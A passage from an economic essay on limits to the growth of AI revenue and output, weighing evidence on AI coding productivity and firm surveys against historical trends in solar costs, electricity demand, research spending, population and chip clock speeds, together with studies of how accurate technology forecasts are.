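| Lines of code | 17.3× |
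| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Software releases | 1.3× |

People still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. With that value, the earlier formula for weak links implies that automating half of all tasks would raise output at most 2.5-fold, compared with 5.9-fold at the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli used for research.

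The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not, and a growing share had hardly any users. The new apps may be low quality, or people may need more time to discover them.

This careful work probably understates what customers get for their money. A release today may contain more improvements than one in 2022. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of their AI spending. If agents learn to review code reliably, one of the main obstacles would disappear.

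Still, the difference between a 17-fold and a 1.3-fold increase matters for revenue, because AI companies charge for writing the code. Suppose a developer costs $150,000 a year and AI makes the developer's finished work worth 30% more. The employer gains $45,000 a year and won't keep paying more than that for AI, no matter how many lines of code it produces.

Most firms across the wider economy report no effect from AI so far. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. In the Census survey, Tabarrok notes, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts.

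These answers are compatible with today's revenue. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which is less than 0.2% of world output. AI could easily be worth that much without most managers noticing. Revenue of $10 trillion would be about 9% of world output, which would be harder to reconcile with these answers.

The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. The same gain across the whole world economy would be worth about $1.6 trillion a year, and firms would lose money by paying more than that for AI. A market that tripled every year from $200 billion would pass that amount in mid-2028. Consumer spending would raise the limit somewhat, and the executives answered before most of the improvements of 2026. But unless they have greatly underestimated what AI will do for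 their firms, revenue can't keep tripling until the end of the decade.

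## What happened when earlier technologies grew large

Other trends have outgrown the conditions that produced them. Solar power, American electricity use and science became large compared with whatever supplied or paid for them. World population growth slowed because people changed their behaviour, and the clock speeds of computer chips stopped rising because they reached physical limits.

| Trend | When it changed | Main cause | What followed |
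|---|---|---|---|
| Falling price of solar panels | Mid-2000s | Demand outgrew the silicon left over from chipmaking | Prices returned to trend, then fell below it |
| US electricity use, growing 7% a year | 1973 | Power stopped getting cheaper and the economy slowed | Growth of a little over 2% a year |
| US research spending as a share of GDP | Mid-1960s | The government stopped raising its share | A fall, then a slow recovery |
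| World population, growing ever faster | Late 1960s | Families had fewer children | Growth below 1% a year |
| Clock speed of processors | About 2005 | Faster chips got too hot | More processors on each chip |

### Solar power and leftover silicon

Between 1970 and 2012, the price of solar panels fell 21.5% with each doubling of total output (Pillai, 2015, *Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics*). Their main raw material is polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. Panel makers were small enough at first to rely on chipmakers' leftover polysilicon (Inside Climate News, *Polysilicon Price Plunge Provides a Ray of Hope for Solar Industry*).

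Because silicon was easy to get, solar companies were slow to secure a supply. The silicon producer Wacker complained that, as late as April 2004, hardly any of them had signed long-term contracts (Sun & Wind Energy, 2005). That year Germany greatly increased its solar subsidies, and demand jumped (The Economist, *Silicon rally*, 2008). The spot price of a kilogram of silicon rose from $24 in 2003 to $400 in 2007 (MIT Technology Review, *Solar Costs Heading Down*, 2008). A new polysilicon plant can take three years to build and bring up to full output (Bernreuter Research, *Polysilicon Market Analysis*), so producers couldn't increase supply quickly. Panel prices stopped falling and for a while went up.

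Most panel makers paid much less than the spot price for silicon because they bought it under contract. Candelise (2012), in *Cost Methodologies Project*, reports that panels needed about 13 grams of silicon per watt in the early 2000s and 7 grams a decade later. At 10 grams per watt, silicon at $400 a kilogram would have cost $4 per watt, about as much as making an entire panel in 2001. But silicon made up at most a third of a panel's cost.

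High prices eventually led companies to build new silicon plants, and panel makers learned to use less silicon. *Relating Product Prices to Long-Run Marginal Cost* (2016) found that panel prices were above the old learning curve in 2008 and 2009, then dropped 40% in 2011 alone. Reichelstein and Sahoo used company accounts to estimate the full cost of making a panel, including the factory. For much of 2012 and 2013, panels sold for less than this full cost because companies had built too many factories. Overcapacity therefore caused part of the price fall, but production costs were also falling faster than the old curve implied.

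The shortage is barely visible over a longer period. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put the inflation-adjusted cost of a panel at $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. Costs fell 8.9% a year from 1980 to 2001 and 11.4% a year from 2001 to 2012, a period that included the shortage. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from 2001 would have predicted $1.46 for 2012, above the actual $1.08.

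*The dynamics of solar PV costs and prices as a challenge* (Candelise, Winskel and Gross, 2013) compares several forecasts with what happened. Forecasts from before 2000 predicted that costs would fall faster than they did, while later ones predicted a slower fall than occurred. A 2005 study based on the learning curve predicted that conventional panels would cost $1 per watt to make in 2023, but manufacturers were already close to that by about 2012. The paper describes a decade in which costs and prices rose and plateaued, then fell rapidly, rather than declining steadily along a curve.

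Solar power is the best precedent for today's memory shortage. As the solar industry grew from a small buyer into a large one, a cheap input became scarce, but solar costs kept falling over the long term. Governments were paying much of the cost of solar power, and panel output grew sixteenfold between 2005 and 2012 even though solar electricity cost more than electricity from coal. AI companies, by contrast, have to find customers or investors willing to pay the higher prices, so a shortage could slow their growth more than it slowed solar's.

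The cycle of shortage and glut continued after the solar industry became the main buyer of polysilicon. Supply tightened again starting in 2020, according to Argus Media. PV Tech's *Polysilicon sector could see shortage by 2028 if leaders cut production* reports a forecast that polysilicon prices in China will hardly rise above $5 a kilogram through 2027, and that a shortage could follow once the weaker producers have closed.

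### Electricity use and the end of cheaper power

American electricity use grew about 7% a year until 1973, doubling every decade. The economy grew about 4% a year, so each dollar of output took roughly 3% more electricity every year. Utilities had been making power cheaper by building larger, more efficient power stations, and customers used more of it as the price fell. By the early 1970s, most of the savings from larger stations had run out. Then the 1973 oil crisis pushed up the price of fuel. Over the next ten years, electricity use grew a little over 2% a year, about as fast as the economy.

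Utilities took a long time to accept that growth in electricity demand had slowed. Each year, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) combined their ten-year forecasts into a national one. *The NERC Fan* (Nelson and Peck, 1985) reviewed these national forecasts and found that they kept predicting a return to fast growth. Each forecast started from the latest actual figure and climbed steeply, so when plotted together they spread out like a fan above actual demand.

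The short-term forecasts would have looked quite good. A forecast that assumes 7% annual growth when the true rate is 2.3% is less than 5% too high after one year but 57% too high after ten. Large power stations could take a decade to plan and build, so utilities had to rely on long-term forecasts, which were the least accurate. They eventually cancelled more than 100 of the nuclear reactors they had ordered.

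National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the errors to an unexpected economic slowdown and to electricity prices. Utilities either didn't expect high prices to last or underestimated how much customers would cut back in response. The slower economy alone would have reduced growth in electricity use from 7% to about 5%. Growth fell another three percentage points, to about 2%, because electricity use stopped growing faster than the economy.

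The share argument predicts this slowdown, but AI forecasters should be careful about citing electricity as evidence for it. Electricity bills were only about 2% of GDP in 1973, so the country could have afforded to spend a rising share on power for decades. Growth slowed when power stopped getting cheaper, long before its share reached any obvious ceiling. The industry's size mattered mainly because it had used up the savings from building larger stations, and the oil crisis determined when the slowdown came.

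### Price's limit on science

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price extrapolated the growth of science to show that it had to stop. He estimated that science had grown tenfold every half century for more than 250 years, a factor of 100,000 in all (The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*). Another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", so Price concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away (Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*).

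Scientific workers were about 2% of the labour force, and research received about 2% of gross national product, according to a review of Price's book in The New York Review of Books. Tenfold growth in 50 years is 4.7% a year. At that rate, scientists would go from 2% to 100% of a fixed workforce in 85 years, which fits Price's "less than a century". But workforces grow, and if this one grew 1.5% a year, reaching 100% would take 126 years.

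Price suspected that the slowdown had already begun. He was nearly right about American research spending, which rose to just under 3% of GDP in 1964, fell to a little over 2% by the late 1970s, and has since climbed to about 3.5%. But he was much too early about researchers, whose share of the workforce in Jones's study was still rising in 1993.

US research spending stopped rising as a share of GDP at 3%, before it reached the ceiling Price calculated. By then the government had other priorities and the race to the Moon was nearly won. People's willingness to pay for a technology can limit its growth long before the economy runs out of money or workers, and that willingness is much harder to forecast.

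### The population forecast that reached infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. An exponential curve would have been too slow, because the growth rate itself had been rising. The best fit was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

As the date approaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the formula's denominator shrinks to zero and the predicted population goes to infinity. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years.

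They explained the curve with a feedback loop. Crowding slows population growth in most animals because they compete for food, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might develop better technology and grow even faster. In their model, population grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square. This equation has the same form as the one for AI that improves its own software, with a gap of about 1 between λ and β, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

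Von Foerster and colleagues wrote playfully but defended the fit. The formula matched the historical estimates to within about 7% on average, and they argued that Napoleon could have used it to predict the date to within 30 years. They also pointed out that they were extending a record of nearly 2,000 years by only 4%. That percentage is misleading because the formula has the population growing from under 3 billion to infinity in those last 69 years.

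| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

The population's growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. But because the population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, it stayed above the prediction for decades. The mathematician Brad Willms observes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the theory was doing well about 25 years after it had failed, while the growth rate showed the change much sooner.

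Better technology continued to make people richer and healthier, but the loop broke because richer families chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a way to halve the birth rate. It has since fallen by about that much, mostly through families' own choices, although some governments, above all China's, used force.

Like 80,000 Hours, Alexander (2019) thinks that slower population growth stopped economic growth from accelerating, and that AI might restart the feedback loop by supplying researchers. The population case is also a reason for caution about that loop. Two thousand years of data fitted the curve, but the data came from a time when prosperity led to more births, so they couldn't show what would happen once prosperity no longer did.

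### Clock speeds and computing per dollar

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it can take each second. The fastest personal computer chips went from about 33 million steps a second (33 megahertz) in 1990 to a billion (1 gigahertz) in 2000. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz, but it got only to 3.8, in late 2004, before Intel gave up on going much faster. The fastest desktop chips today run at about 6 gigahertz.

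The earlier increases depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the amount of charge it stores per volt. Suppose engineers make transistors 1.4 times smaller in each direction and run them 1.4 times faster. Twice as many fit in the same area, and each has 1.4 times less capacitance. What happens to the heat depends on the voltage.

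| | Voltage falls 1.4-fold | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Power per transistor | Half | The same |
| Transistors per unit of area | Double | Double |
| Heat per unit of area | The same | Double |

For 30 years engineers could lower the voltage with each generation of chips, so chips became faster without getting hotter. In the early 2000s this stopped working, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. Chipmakers could still make transistors smaller, but could no longer run them much faster without overheating the chip.

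Transistor counts continued to grow as before, but chipmakers began using the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processors released up to 2014. All the transistor counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. To use the additional processors, programmers had to split their work into parts that could run at the same time, which is difficult for many programs but easy for graphics and neural networks. The chips that now train AI developed from this shift to parallel processing.

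The size of the chip industry had little to do with this break, since an industry a tenth as large would have hit the same voltage limit. The case is still useful to AI forecasters because it shows that progress can continue after one method stalls. Higher clock speeds were one way to get more computing for a dollar, and engineers found another. A forecaster who measured progress by clock speed would have wrongly concluded in 2005 that progress was over.

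### How often cost trends last

Historians remember these five trends because they changed, so the cases can't show how often trends change. A fair estimate would require a large sample of technologies chosen without regard to how their trends ended.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting rules on cost and production data for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They included everything that met some basic standards. For every possible starting date, they fitted each rule to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with what happened. Wright's law, another name for the learning curve, gave the best forecasts. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good.

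Their forecast for solar power is a good test because their data ended in 2009, just after a silicon shortage had raised prices. They extended the long-term trend anyway, since industry experts considered the price rise temporary. For 2020 they predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for home systems, with an expected error of about a factor of two either way. Large solar plants typically cost two-thirds as much, which implies a forecast of 4 cents for those plants. Argus Media puts the average cost of solar power in 2020 at 3.7 cents.

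Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went on to ask how large the errors should be. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount each year, plus a random shock that never wears off. The typical squared error of a forecast is then proportional to

t + t²/m

where t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term grows because shocks add up. The second grows faster, because a small mistake in the slope matters more the further the line extends. In practice, errors were larger than this simple version implies, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next.

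Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. So if AI chips behave like the other technologies and their performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, we can estimate the error in a forecast for them. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the factor shown, above or below the forecast.

| Years ahead | Forecast gain in performance per dollar | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 16 years of data |
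|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 5 | 7.3× | 3.7× | 3.0× |
| 10 | 54× | 10× | 5.7× |

With five years of data, the forecast for five years ahead is a 7.3-fold gain, but anything from twofold to 27-fold would be normal. A technology can therefore stay within the expected range and still miss the forecast by enough to ruin a business plan. This range already accounts for occasional lasting changes in trend, because some of the technologies in the data went through them.

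The best evidence that cost trends last is that longer records gave better forecasts. Farmer and Lafond tried different amounts of past data and got the smallest errors with 16 years, the most they could test properly. If rates of improvement often changed permanently, the oldest data would have made the forecasts worse. AI forecasters who start their trend lines in 2024 are assuming that older data is less useful for AI than it was for these technologies.

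Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full history. One was nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out, so the results make cost trends look more dependable than they are. Even for the remaining 53, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred. In other tests, forecasts have been too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison for six energy technologies in which every method predicted too little progress.

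### When production slows

All these tests concern costs, and Farmer and Lafond's early work suggests that production strays from exponential growth more than costs do. The five cases fit this pattern, since solar panels and computing kept getting cheaper while electricity use, research spending and population settled into slower growth. Growth in a quantity eventually requires more customers, money or people than exist, but a cost can halve many times without using up any comparable resource.

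If producers learn by producing, costs fall as cumulative production grows, a relationship known as Wright's law. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of AI chips by 20%. While cumulative production grows 2.5-fold a year, costs fall 25% a year. If that growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year, costs would fall only 10% a year under Wright's law. Moore's law would still predict a 25% annual fall, because it treats costs as depending only on time.

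Past data can't settle which of the two laws is right. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for nearly every technology, which makes the laws almost indistinguishable, and they had hardly any cases in which production fell much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement is little evidence that either is accurate.

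Even Wright's law can give different forecasts depending on whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) found this for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water. With the same learning rate, forecasts differed substantially depending on whether manufacturers learned from all production worldwide or only from their own region or type of machine. For AI chips, a forecaster would have to decide whether Google learns from Nvidia's production, and whether either company still learns much from the production of billions of phone chips.
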